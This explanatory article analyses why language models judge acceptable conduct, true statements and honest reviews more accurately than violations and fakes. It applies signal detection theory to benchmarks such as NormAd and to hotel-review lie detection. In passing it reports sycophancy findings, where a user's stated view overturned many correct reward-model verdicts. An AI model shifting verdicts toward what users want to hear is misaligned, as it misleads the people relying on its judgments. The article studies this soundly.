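# When language models judge acceptable cases better than unacceptable ones: is it agreement bias?

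## What the accuracy gap is and what can cause it

People often ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge whether a remark was rude, a sentence is grammatical or a message breaks a platform's rules. Researchers who test these judgments repeatedly find that models get more of the acceptable cases right than of the unacceptable ones. Models also do better on true statements than on false ones, and on sound work than on faulty work. A tendency to agree is a common and plausible explanation, but several other faults produce the same gap in test scores, and some of them have nothing to do with agreement.

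Suppose a guest at a dinner in India eats with her left hand, and someone asks a model whether this is socially acceptable. "Yes" is the wrong answer because Indian dining custom treats eating with the left hand as disrespectful, but "yes" would be correct if she had used her right hand. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested models on etiquette cases like this one from 75 countries. The models did worse when someone broke the custom, and the paper suggested that a bias towards agreement might explain this.

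The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on acceptable cases minus its accuracy on unacceptable ones. A model that judges 90% of acceptable cases and 60% of unacceptable ones correctly has a gap of 30 points. A model that too readily judges cases unacceptable has a negative gap.

### Why one overall score hides the gap

The 90/60 model's overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. It scores 87% when there are nine acceptable cases for every unacceptable one, 75% when there are equal numbers of each, and 63% when there are nine unacceptable cases for every acceptable one. A model that approved every case would score 90% on the first of these tests, which is higher than the 90/60 model's score.

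Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on acceptable cases and the accuracy on unacceptable cases, so it doesn't depend on the mix of the two. Here it is (90 + 60) / 2 = 75% on all three tests. The model that approves everything gets 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

The choice of score can determine which judge a company uses. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 labelled items, 83 of them safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless items. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher overall accuracy, 90% against 85%, because harmless items make up more than nine-tenths of the set. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. B also has the wider gap between its accuracy on harmless items and on violations, 35 points against A's 9.

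Collot and colleagues also show that a weak judge shrinks every real difference between the systems it is used to compare. The measured difference is the real one multiplied by the sum of the judge's two accuracies minus 1, which for the 90/60 model is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5. If acceptable conduct is really 10 points more common in one set of cases than in another, the measured difference will be 5 points.

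Balanced accuracy still does not show the gap. A model with 75% accuracy on both kinds of case scores 75%, and so does one with 90% on either kind and 60% on the other. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could judge when to call a software tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

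### Separating skill from leaning

Psychologists have used signal detection theory to study this problem since the 1950s. In this theory, each case gives a judge some amount of evidence that it is acceptable. Acceptable cases give more evidence on average, but the evidence is noisy, so some of them give little and some unacceptable cases give a lot. The judge approves every case whose evidence is above a threshold. The score depends on how much the evidence differs between the two kinds of case and on where the threshold is.

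Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, used the theory for people who judge whether sentences sound acceptable. Some people, they note, are reluctant to call any sentence unacceptable, while others reject anything slightly odd. Their set-up carries over to language models without change. Two rates go into it:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of acceptable cases that the judge approves.
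- FA, the false-alarm rate, is the share of unacceptable cases that the judge approves. Accuracy on unacceptable cases is therefore 1 − FA.

From these come the sensitivity d' ("d-prime"), which measures how well the judge tells the two kinds apart, and the criterion c, which locates the threshold:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25. When c is zero, the threshold is midway between the two kinds of case. A negative c means the judge says "acceptable" more readily.

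For the 90/60 model, H is 0.90 and FA is 0.40, which gives d' = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c = −0.51. If the threshold moved to the midpoint and d' stayed the same, the model would get about 78% right on both kinds of case. On this account, the leaning lowers balanced accuracy by three points, from 78% to 75%, and produces the whole 30-point gap.

Wixted (2026) gives a starker example in *Signal Detection Theory*. Two people try to tell faces they have studied from new ones. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old. Judged by average accuracy, 84% against 74%, the first person has the better memory, yet d' is 2.0 for both. Wixted therefore rejects the average of the two accuracies as a measure of ability. This conflicts less with Collot and colleagues than it appears to, because the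 two measures suit different purposes. A score used to choose a judge that will be used as it stands should include the judge's leaning, since that leaning will cause errors, while a score of what a model can tell apart should exclude it.

Applying the formulas to the two safety judges, with "harmless" as the approving answer, gives a d' of about 1.8 and a c of −0.2 for Judge A, and a d' of about 1.6 and a c of −0.6 for Judge B. With A's threshold, B would catch roughly 73% of the violations instead of 57%, so most of its apparent failure to recognize violations came from a tendency to answer "harmless".

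Sign conventions differ between papers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) counts the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit, so a low c in its results means the model is readier to refuse. Wixted prints the formula for c without its minus sign, though the worked example keeps it. The formulas also break down when a judge approves every acceptable case, because z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is to subtract half a case, so 25 out of 25 becomes 24.5 out of 25, or 0.98.

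A deeper worry is that the formulas assume the bell curves for the two kinds of case have equal spreads. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models in 168,000 trials of factual judgment and found unequal spreads in all of them. A statistic that would be 1 for equal spreads was as low as 0.52. When the spreads differ, moving the threshold changes the d' calculated from a single pair of rates, even if the judge tells the cases apart as well as before. Dong and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-8B. A difference in d' as small as the one between Judge A and Judge B is therefore weak evidence that one judge tells the cases apart better than the other.

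A model's c also depends on how it is prompted, so a finding that a model leans towards approval applies to the way it was asked. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. All 13 were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. With other factors held constant, the type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in c and 8% of the variation in d'. Smaller details of the prompt matter too. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, and their answers often depended on which option the prompt named first.

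A leaning also cannot explain why a judge would approve unacceptable cases more often than acceptable ones, because it raises or lowers approvals of both together. Laubrock found models with below-chance sensitivity, which rated AI-written texts as less AI-like than human ones. A shifted threshold cannot produce that result, so the evidence the models rely on must tend to point the wrong way.

### The same score from ignorance

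A negative c is easy to read as a soft heart. The following arithmetic is a reason not to.

Suppose a model judges 90 unacceptable cases. Fifty are obvious, such as a guest insulting the host, and the model rejects them all. The other forty break a rule the model never learned, such as the rule about the left hand. The model can't tell these from acceptable dinners, so it approves 90% of them, the same rate as for acceptable cases. It therefore rejects only four of the forty and gets 54 of the 90 right, or 60%.

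Like the previous model, this one judges 90% of acceptable cases and 60% of unacceptable cases correctly, which gives d' = 1.53 and c = −0.51. But this model has no bias toward approval. It condemns every violation it detects, so it accepts unacceptable cases only when it fails to detect the violation.

Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, made the general point with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated observers sorting 5 cm and 7 cm lines into short and long, with tails that stretched or shrank the perceived length by 13%. The threshold stayed at 6 cm throughout, but the illusion still changed c, while d' stayed the same. A change in what a judge perceives can produce the same hits and false alarms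 as a change in how much it demands, so c can measure a bias but not identify its source. A missing rule acts like the tails, because it makes some violations look better than they are.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. A stricter threshold moves the leaning model from 90% accuracy on acceptable cases and 60% on unacceptable ones to 78% on both. The ignorant model needs the rule it is missing. It cannot tell its forty hidden violations from acceptable cases, so it can reject more of them only by rejecting acceptable cases at the same rate. Making it strict enough to equalize its two accuracies would lower its balanced accuracy from 75% to 69%.

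The model's accuracy gap also depends heavily on which violations the test's writer chose. With 80 plain violations and 10 obscure ones, the same model gets 81 of 90 right, or 90%, and the gap disappears. Dong and colleagues similarly object that a criterion computed from any benchmark's labels depends on that benchmark's mix of examples, so it can't be compared with one computed from another benchmark.

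Approving whatever shows no visible fault differs from what people tend to mean by agreement bias, which is a reluctance to condemn a fault the judge has noticed. It is still a leaning in a sense, because a judge could instead demand positive signs of good manners before approving anything. But most ordinary conduct breaks no rule, and a judge who treated every unfamiliar custom as an offence would usually do worse.

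### Five candidate causes

Agreement bias is an umbrella term for a leaning towards assent whatever the case. It covers affirmation bias and leniency, which discussions often run together. With the rivals, the list of causes is:

- Affirmation bias is a tendency to affirm whatever proposition the question contains. Survey researchers call it acquiescence and know it well in people. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the human effect.
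- Leniency is a tendency towards the favourable verdict on the conduct or the work, however the question runs.
- Yes-bias is a preference for the word "yes" itself, apart from what it means in the question.
- Sycophancy is a shift towards what the user believes, did or wants to hear.
- Missing knowledge is the fault of the previous example: the model does not know the rule that makes the case unacceptable.

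Affirmation bias, leniency and yes-bias look identical when the question is "Is this acceptable?", because a model that answers "yes" also affirms the proposition and approves of Sarah. Asking the same question about more cases would measure the combined effect more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the three biases.

Reversing the question helps distinguish some of the causes. If someone asks "Is this unacceptable?" about the same dinner, "yes" now means that what Sarah did was unacceptable, and "no" means it was acceptable. The table shows what each cause predicts for the 90/60 model, assuming the cause acts alone and equally strongly in both wordings.

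| Cause | Accuracy on acceptable / unacceptable cases under "Is this unacceptable?" | What should shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation bias | 60% / 90%: the gap changes sign | A neutral choice between two verdicts |
| Yes-bias | 60% / 90%: the gap changes sign | Answer words other than "yes" and "no" |
| Leniency | 90% / 60%: the gap stays | A stricter standard for approval |
| Missing knowledge | 90% / 60%: the gap stays | A statement of the rule |
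| Sycophancy | Follows the user's view in either wording | A user with no stake and no stated view |

Reversing the question does not separate affirmation bias from yes-bias, because either one would make the accuracy gap flip. To tell them apart, a tester can keep the proposition and change the answer words, for instance by asking whether "this is acceptable" is correct or incorrect. Because "yes" is no longer an answer, this removes the effect of yes-bias but not of affirmation bias. Reversal also fails to separate leniency from missing knowledge, since the gap stays the same in both cases. Here the tester can state the rule in the prompt. A model that lacked only the rule should then catch the violation, while a lenient one should still let it pass at least some of the time.

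A sycophantic model will tend to clear Sarah if she asks and condemn her if her offended host asks, whether the question says "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The direct test for sycophancy is to state a view and see whether the model's verdict changes to match it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, by adding "I think the answer is ..." to the question. Across five reward models and four question sets, the added view overturned between 12% and 87% of correct verdicts. A test that states no view and describes a stranger's dinner gives a model few cues about what the user hopes to hear, although the model may still take the question's wording as a hint.

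Label imbalance, a large surplus of one kind of case in the test set, does not cause the gap, because each of the two accuracies is calculated from only one kind of case. A surplus of acceptable dinners does hide the gap, because the overall score then mostly reflects the cases the model judges well. It also means that accuracy on unacceptable dinners is measured on few cases, like the 83 violations among the 1,000 items above.

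### What reversed questions have turned up

Dong and colleagues applied the reversal to questions about physical situations, such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room. They asked 16 open models the standard question and three reversed ones, including "Is using the tool a mistake?". All 16 leaned against using the tool when asked the standard question.

Four of the models, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, appeared cautious because they preferred to answer "no". They said "yes" to 15–20% of the standard questions and, with one exception, to 9–26% of the reversed ones, so they appeared to favor using the tool when "no" meant "go ahead". Seven other models kept their stance through every reversal. Five of these seven said "yes, a mistake" or its equivalent on 75–90% of the reversed questions, which shows that they did lean against using the tool. The remaining five models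 gave mixed or unusable results.

To sort the models, Dong and colleagues express both sets of answers as decisions for or against the tool. They then treat the threshold on the standard wording as a stance plus a word preference, and the threshold on the reversed wording as the same stance minus the same preference. The average of the two thresholds gives the stance, and half their difference gives the preference. Because the reversed answers were noisier, this method is better for sorting models than for exact measurement. Like the table, it can't distinguish a reluctance to affirm any proposition from a preference for the word "no". Either way, these four models lean toward answering "no", the opposite of what agreement bias would suggest.

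Braun also reports a leaning towards "no", but the scoring deserves a second look. The study gave five models short legal tasks. In one, the neutral wording asked whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void", and other wordings asked "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes-no question 31% to 203% more often than they picked the second option under the neutral wording. Four of the five also gave more "no" answers to the "disagree" question, where "no" means the clause is valid. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning.

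That last comparison sets "no" answers against earlier choices of the second option, although "no" to the "disagree" question stands for the first. Reversed answers have to be converted back into verdicts before they can be compared. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option 2,915 times under the neutral wording. If it had kept to those verdicts, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question just as often, but it did so only 1,390 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral verdicts implied. Relative to those verdicts, the models said "no" too often to the plain question and "yes" too often to the "disagree" question. That looks more like a drift towards the second verdict, or confusion over a double negative, than a preference for a particular word. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

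One leaning can also hide another. In the five models that said "yes" to most of the reversed questions, Dong and colleagues found a mild preference for "yes" that made the models' reluctance look smaller on the standard wording than on the reversed wording. Similarly, a lenient model that prefers the word "no" might show no gap on "Is this acceptable?", because its leniency favours "yes" while its word preference favours "no". On "Is this unacceptable?", both would favour "no", the answer that clears Sarah, so the gap would be wide.

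## Etiquette in 75 countries

The dinner guest who eats with her left hand comes from NormAd, a test that Rao and colleagues built to see whether models can adjust their judgments to a country's customs. They took the customs from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with members of each community. GPT-4 turned its advice on dining, visits, gifts and basic manners into very short stories, each followed by a question such as "Is what Alice did socially acceptable?" Every story has one of three labels:

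- In a "yes" story, someone follows a custom. Alice passes a plate with her right hand in India.
- In a "no" story, someone breaks a custom. Michael finishes everything on his plate in Egypt, where leaving a little food shows appreciation.
- A "neutral" story comes with a rule that has nothing to do with it. Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly in Mexico, and the rule is about complimenting the food.

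The model reads each story three times, with different context each time. The first time it gets only the country's name. The second time it also gets an abstract value, such as "hygiene in dining". The third time it gets the rule itself, such as "avoid eating with your left hand", but not the country's name. It can answer "yes", "no" or "neither".

GPT-4 also checked the stories against their rules and rewrote the ones that didn't fit. The final set has 2,633 stories: 943 "yes", 875 "no" and 815 "neutral". These counts are close enough that label imbalance can't distort the results much. Some labels may be wrong, though. When crowd workers checked a sample of 300 stories, the majority endorsed the label in 87% of cases.

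Two graduate students who had the rule in front of them got 96% of the "yes" stories right, 92% of the "no" stories and 98% of the neutral ones. So people also do worse on "no" stories than on "yes" stories, but only by four points.

The models did worse. With the rule, GPT-4 scored 88% overall, Mistral 7B 82% and Llama 2 70B 71%. With only the country, the best models scored between 51% and 56%. Rao and colleagues also averaged the results of five of the stronger models and split them by label. There was a gap in accuracy between "yes" and "no" stories, and accuracy on "no" stories rose as the context became more specific. On neutral stories, the five models averaged only 42%, even with the rule. The paper's explanation includes both sycophancy and agreement bias, with overconfidence as another possible cause of the neutral result.

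An average over five models can hide opposite leanings, and the paper's appendix suggests that this one does. The appendix lists precision, recall and F1, three standard accuracy measures, averaged over the labels. A model that answered "neutral" to every story would score 0.10, 0.33 and 0.16. One 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 has exactly these scores at every level of context, so it either always answered "neutral" or gave unusable replies that the scoring counted as neutral. Llama 2 70B, one of the five models in the average, scored 0.52, 0.34 and 0.17 when it had only the country. That is close to what a model with one fixed answer would get, but one that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.18, so Llama 2 70B wasn't approving every story.

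### What the design leaves open

NormAd doesn't test for sycophancy in the strict sense, because nobody tells the model what they think of Alice. A later section covers tests that add a user's opinion.

NormAd also never reverses the question, so it can't separate affirmation bias, yes-bias and leniency. "Yes" always came first in the list of answers, so a preference for the first option would affect the scores in the same way.

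Missing knowledge would push them that way too, because of how GPT-4 wrote the stories. Its instructions asked for customs that are proper in one country and not in others. They also told it to leave out any cultural background and never to spell out a faux pas. The typical "no" story therefore shows ordinary conduct, like finishing one's dinner, that only local knowledge makes rude. The typical "yes" story shows a courtesy that would pass almost anywhere. A model with good general manners and no local knowledge would approve most of both. (GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, which Rao and colleagues admit may have helped it.)

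### Supplying the rule

Telling a model the rule helps separate ignorance from leniency, and NormAd does this at its third level of context. The models it originally tested are now outdated, but accuracy by label is available for newer ones. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, ran the test on five small open models and two much stronger commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used a corrected set of 2,615 stories, in which NormAd's creators had rewritten 219 of the neutral ones.

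| Model | Country only: % right on yes / no / neutral | Gap (yes minus no) | With the rule: % right on yes / no / neutral | Gap (yes minus no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.2 / 91.4 / 0.0 | +4.8 | 96.3 / 96.9 / 84.1 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.5 / 62.3 / 1.0 | +34.2 | 98.3 / 96.2 / 71.8 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 93.8 / 62.2 / 3.4 | +31.6 | 98.0 / 92.7 / 26.6 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.7 / 68.8 / 0.0 | +23.9 | 95.9 / 99.0 / 9.4 | −3.1 |
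| Gemma 4 E4B | 94.0 / 42.5 / 4.6 | +51.5 | 97.3 / 96.7 / 41.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78.0 / 70.3 / 12.5 | +7.7 | 74.4 / 97.1 / 52.6 | −22.7 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 52.4 / 62.6 / 12.0 | −10.2 | 84.6 / 66.5 / 43.0 | +18.1 |

Given only the country, the seven models average 86% on stories of proper conduct (where the correct answer is "yes") and 66% on violations (where it is "no"), a gap of about 20 points. Given the rule, they average 92% on both. The rule adds 26 points on violations and only six on proper conduct, as one would expect if the models had mostly not known the customs. Two small models still have large gaps with the rule, but in opposite directions. The other five have gaps of at most six points.

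Singh and colleagues also removed the "neither" option and repeated the test on the "yes" and "no" stories alone. GPT-5.6 Luna approved 40% of the violations when it had only the country, 25% when it also had the value, and under 3% when it had the rule. It rejected no more than 3% of the proper conduct in any of these three conditions.

Any leaning causes fewer errors once the cases become easy to tell apart, but this explains only part of the change. If Luna's sensitivity had risen and its criterion had stayed the same, it would still have approved about 9% of the violations. Its apparent leaning also shrank, as expected if much of it came from ignorance.

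The same pattern appears in individual stories. In one, Chris cleans his plate at a friend's house to show he liked the meal. GPT-3.5 judged this acceptable when told only that the country valued respect for the host, but unacceptable once given the rule that guests should leave a little food. Gift customs, which can depend on the number or colour of the flowers, were the hardest category for most of the original models and for the newer ones on average. Given only the country, Gemma accepted all 22 violations of Latin American gift customs, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 19 and Gemini accepted one.

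Gemini's result may partly reflect its reasoning as well as its knowledge, because it always reasons before it answers, while Luna ran with reasoning switched off. When Gemma wrote a short rationale before its verdict, its balanced accuracy when given only the country rose from 72% to 79%, although the two runs used slightly different software. Gemma seems to have learned some customs that it didn't use when it answered immediately. "Missing knowledge" in this test therefore includes both customs a model never learned and customs it learned but didn't use.

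Stating the rule gives the model information, but it also signals that there is a rule to enforce, and the prompt instructs the model to judge by that rule alone. This might make a lenient judge strict, which weakens the check. Luna also improved when given the value, and a phrase like "hygiene in dining" hints at the relevant custom without stating what to do. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, since even an abstract value may make a model stricter.

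Models also don't always follow a stated rule. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on documented customs, including ones that contradict what a model would say by default. For countries outside the English-speaking world, it reports that models followed such a norm in 61–67% of cases when the prompt left out the country and in 88–92% when the prompt named it. A model that ignores a rule given without a country may be treating the rule as inapplicable rather than being lenient, so a tester should name the country too.

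*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the NormAd stories with and without the relevant rule. The prompt named the country in both conditions and, when it gave the rule, described it as always accurate. Adding the rule raised overall accuracy from 43–51% to 64–71% for seven small open models, and from 56% to 79% for the larger Gemma 2 27B. Giving the same answer every time scores between 31% and 36%.

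One model, Mistral 7B, still leaned somewhat toward approval. When it was given the rule and had to choose between "yes" and "no", it approved 14% of the violations and rejected only 1% of the proper conduct. Mistral 7B was also one of the five models in the original average, so agreement bias may partly explain the original result for those models.

### The trouble with "neither"

The low scores on neutral stories have a different cause. In one story, Alex shares lunch with an unexpected friend. When the prompt contains only the story and the word "Mexico", the sensible answer is that Alex's behavior is acceptable, but NormAd marks this wrong because the label depends on an irrelevant rule that isn't in the prompt. This is Singh and colleagues' main objection to the benchmark, and it explains why the seven models average 5% on neutral stories at this level and why two of them get none right.

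With the rule in view the question is answerable, and the average rises to 47%, close to the 42% of the original study. But the prompt doesn't explain what "neither" means. It could mean that the rule doesn't apply, or that the conduct is borderline. Singh and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the prompt, in three versions:

| Added sentence | % right on neutral stories | % right on yes and no stories |
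|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 92 |
| Permits "neither" for unclear cases, defines nothing | 66 | 89 |
| Defines "neither" as "the rule does not apply" | 80 | 79 |
| Defines all three answers | 73 | 93 |

Just telling the models they could use the third answer closed much of the shortfall. Defining all three answers raised accuracy on neutral stories by 26 points without lowering it on the other stories. A large part of the failure therefore occurred because the models avoided an option that the question didn't explain, so the question was as much at fault as the models.

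The direction of the errors also counts against agreement bias. A rough estimate from the averages that Singh and colleagues publish is that models shown the rule wrongly answered "no" to about a third of all neutral stories and "yes" to about 15%. Agreement bias should produce more "yes" errors than "no" errors. The models may be looking for the rule in the story and, when they don't find it, concluding that someone broke it. In another neutral story, Maria greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule says to dress neatly, but the story never mentions her clothes.

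Small models also confuse relevance with approval. When asked only whether the rule was relevant to the action, Mistral 7B, Gemma and Ministral answered that it was irrelevant 55 to 60 percentage points more often when the character broke the rule than when the character followed it. Neither commercial model made this mistake when given the rule.

Ki and colleagues also found that "neither" was the hardest label, and they too attributed this to agreement bias. But their models tended to judge both "yes" and "no" stories correctly, and a model biased towards agreeing should struggle with violations first.

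Models don't avoid neutral positions in every task. *CultureForest* (2026) let them answer cultural questions in their own words and found that they rarely went against a norm. Smaller models often took no position, with more than 40–50% of their output rated neutral. Giving advice is a different task from judging a story, but this result makes a general bias against neutral answers unlikely.

### Models that are stricter than people

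If models generally leaned towards approval, they should also be too tolerant in other tests of manners. Several results from 2026 point the other way. When given the rule and forced to answer "yes" or "no", five of the seven models that Singh and colleagues tested erred towards strictness, in that the share of proper conduct they rejected was larger than the share of violations they approved. Ministral was the strictest, rejecting 41% of the proper conduct and approving no violations. When given only the country, it accepted 52% of the proper conduct if it could answer "neither", but rejected 90% when that option was removed.

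*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) makes the broadest comparison between models and people. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Each scenario placed a behaviour, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society.

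All four models predicted ratings that were less accepting than the real ones, by between 0.19 and 0.64 points on a scale five points wide. Because the models answered with numbers, a preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain this. The human sample might explain some of it, since 70% of the participants were students, their mean age was 28, and young people may be more tolerant than their societies. The models were also predicting other people's ratings, so the result measures how strict they expect people to be, and only indirectly how strictly the models themselves would judge.

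Eriksson and colleagues also found that the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. For many scenarios, the models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. Such errors would produce the gap in NormAd, because a model that applies roughly the same manners everywhere will miss a prohibition that holds in only a few places. The study can't show whether the models lacked the local knowledge or failed to use it.

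Models can also be strict when a custom conflicts with what someone wants. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built such conflicts partly from NormAd stories. For example, a guest in India can either wait for the host to begin or eat while the food is hot. They put 63 scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked models the same questions. Qwen, GPT and Llama models chose the customary action more often than people did. OLMo leaned strongly towards personal preference, and DeepSeek and Mistral came closest to the human rate.

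These leanings depend on the set-up. In the main benchmark, which used a different prompt and far more scenarios, Mistral chose the customary action almost every time, while Llama and GPT most often put preference ahead of custom. "Stricter than people" therefore fairly describes three models in one survey, but it doesn't reliably predict how any of them would behave under another prompt.

The human answers also raise a problem for NormAd's labels. Borah and colleagues' participants agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. In a small check by Rao and colleagues, students from China, India and South Korea judged stories from their own countries with the value supplied. The Chinese and Indian students matched the label on every violation, but the South Korean students matched it on only 60%. The check used just a handful of stories per country, so the South Korean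 result could be chance. It could also mean that local people share some of the tolerance NormAd counts as error.

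## Judging whether a statement is honest

People tend to believe what others tell them. Psychologists call this truth-bias and measure it as the share of statements that a person judges honest. If half of the statements in a test are lies, a share above 50% indicates truth-bias. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains it with truth-default theory, according to which people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. He argues that this usually serves them well because most statements are honest.

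Early chatbots showed the same tendency more strongly. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from models such as GPT-3.5. People were right 50–53% of the time and called 59–64% of the statements honest. The models, which are long out of date, called 67–99% honest.

### Eight models and 200 hotel reviews

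Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, ran a similar test on eight newer models. Four were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Each model judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them honest and half made up, under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgments. In the neutral prompt, the researchers asked whether the writer "was lying or telling the truth". In the second, they said that the text might be deceptive or truthful, and in the third, they said that half of the reviews were deceptive.

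| Model | Reasoning model? | Neutral prompt: % right on honest / fake | "Might be deceptive": honest / fake | "Half are deceptive": honest / fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 75 / 59 | 74 / 75 | 74 / 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 86 / 53 | 39 / 80 | 52 / 74 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 95 / 10 | 80 / 42 | 81 / 32 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 96 / 7 | 98 / 8 | 85 / 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 99 / 10 | 98 / 12 | 97 / 27 |
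| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 92 / 33 | 74 / 43 | 61 / 50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 64 / 44 | 54 / 47 | 55 / 50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 58 / 52 | 53 / 50 | 22 / 79 |

Barkett and colleagues' main comparison pairs a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from each of three companies. On average, the reasoning models classified 59.3% of the reviews as honest, and the others 71.0%. In one pair, however, the reasoning model, R1, classified more reviews as honest than V3 did under every prompt. The comparison also leaves out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Including them reverses the order, with averages of 66.6% for the reasoning models and 63.8% for the others.

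The reasoning models' average of 59.3% is no higher than either human figure the paper uses, though its abstract describes even these models as more truth-biased than people. The human figures, from Markowitz and Hancock, are 63.9% under the neutral prompt and 59.3% when people knew that half of the statements were lies. The comparison is also loose, because the earlier study used other material besides hotel reviews.

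GPT-4.1 looks like a much worse lie detector than o3, since it caught 10% of the fake reviews under the neutral prompt and o3 caught 59%. The formulas from the first section, with "honest" as the approving answer, suggest otherwise:

GPT-4.1: d' = z(0.99) − z(0.90) = 2.33 − 1.28 = 1.05, and c = −(2.33 + 1.28) / 2 = −1.80

o3: d' = z(0.75) − z(0.41) = 0.67 + 0.23 = 0.90, and c = −(0.67 − 0.23) / 2 = −0.22

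By this measure, the two models tell honest reviews from fake ones about equally well, but they differ in how much evidence of lying it takes for them to reject a review. Their average d' values over the three prompts are even closer, at about 1.06 for GPT-4.1 and 1.04 for o3. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 would get about 70% of both kinds right if its threshold were at the midpoint. This estimate is rough because GPT-4.1 rejected just one honest review under that prompt, and rejecting a second would have lowered its d' to 0.77.

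The prompt can also reverse a model's bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews honest under the neutral prompt, but only 29% when told that the text might be deceptive. Its c rose from −0.5 to about +0.6.

### Is this sycophancy?

Barkett and colleagues write that high accuracy on honest reviews and low accuracy on fake ones "reflect sycophantic behavior". But the user in this test expresses no opinion, didn't write the review and has no stake in it, so the model has nothing to defer to. If anything, the second and third prompts hint at suspicion. Yet with the second prompt, the share of "honest" verdicts from GPT-4.1, one of the models they call sycophantic, only fell from 94.5% to 93%. Elsewhere in the paper, Barkett and colleagues more carefully call truth-bias and sycophancy "potentially related".

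Yes-bias and affirmation bias don't fit well either, because the model chooses between two verdicts, neither of which is "yes". The model may still be lenient towards the writer. It may also prefer the option named last, which is honesty in all three prompts.

Another possibility is that the texts contain very little evidence of whether the writer is being honest. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. They counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. Supposed signs of lying, such as vague wording or fewer uses of "I", had almost no correlation with deception in these texts. Language models scored close to chance on these texts, although some did well on older datasets.

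With simple prompts, the models, including the larger ones, called most of the arguments honest. When prompted to reason step by step, they leaned towards "deceptive". So reasoning may change a model's threshold for calling an argument deceptive without making it better at spotting lies. That would also fit the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.1.

The hotel reviews must contain some usable cues, or o3 could not reach a d' of about 1, but those cues may not be signs of lying. The honest reviews came from real sources, while the researchers who built the collection commissioned the fake ones, so the two sets may differ in style for other reasons. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that artefacts like this explain much of the earlier success in detecting lies from text.

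### When believing is the right default

If a text contains little evidence either way, a good judge should fall back on how common lies are. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that produces the fewest errors when a share p of the statements are honest:

best c = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / d'

When half of the statements are honest, the best c is zero. GPT-4.1's c of −1.80 under the neutral prompt would be best if about 87% of the reviews were honest. On a website where 90% of the reviews are honest, GPT-4.1 would get 90% right and o3 only 73%, though trusting every review would also score 90%. So GPT-4.1's threshold is poor for this test but might be sensible for ordinary reviews, provided that missing a fake is no worse than rejecting an honest review.

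This defence fails for the third prompt, which told the models that half of the reviews were fake. GPT-4.1 became stricter, and its c moved from −1.80 to about −1.25, but the best c was zero, and the model still called 85% of the reviews honest.

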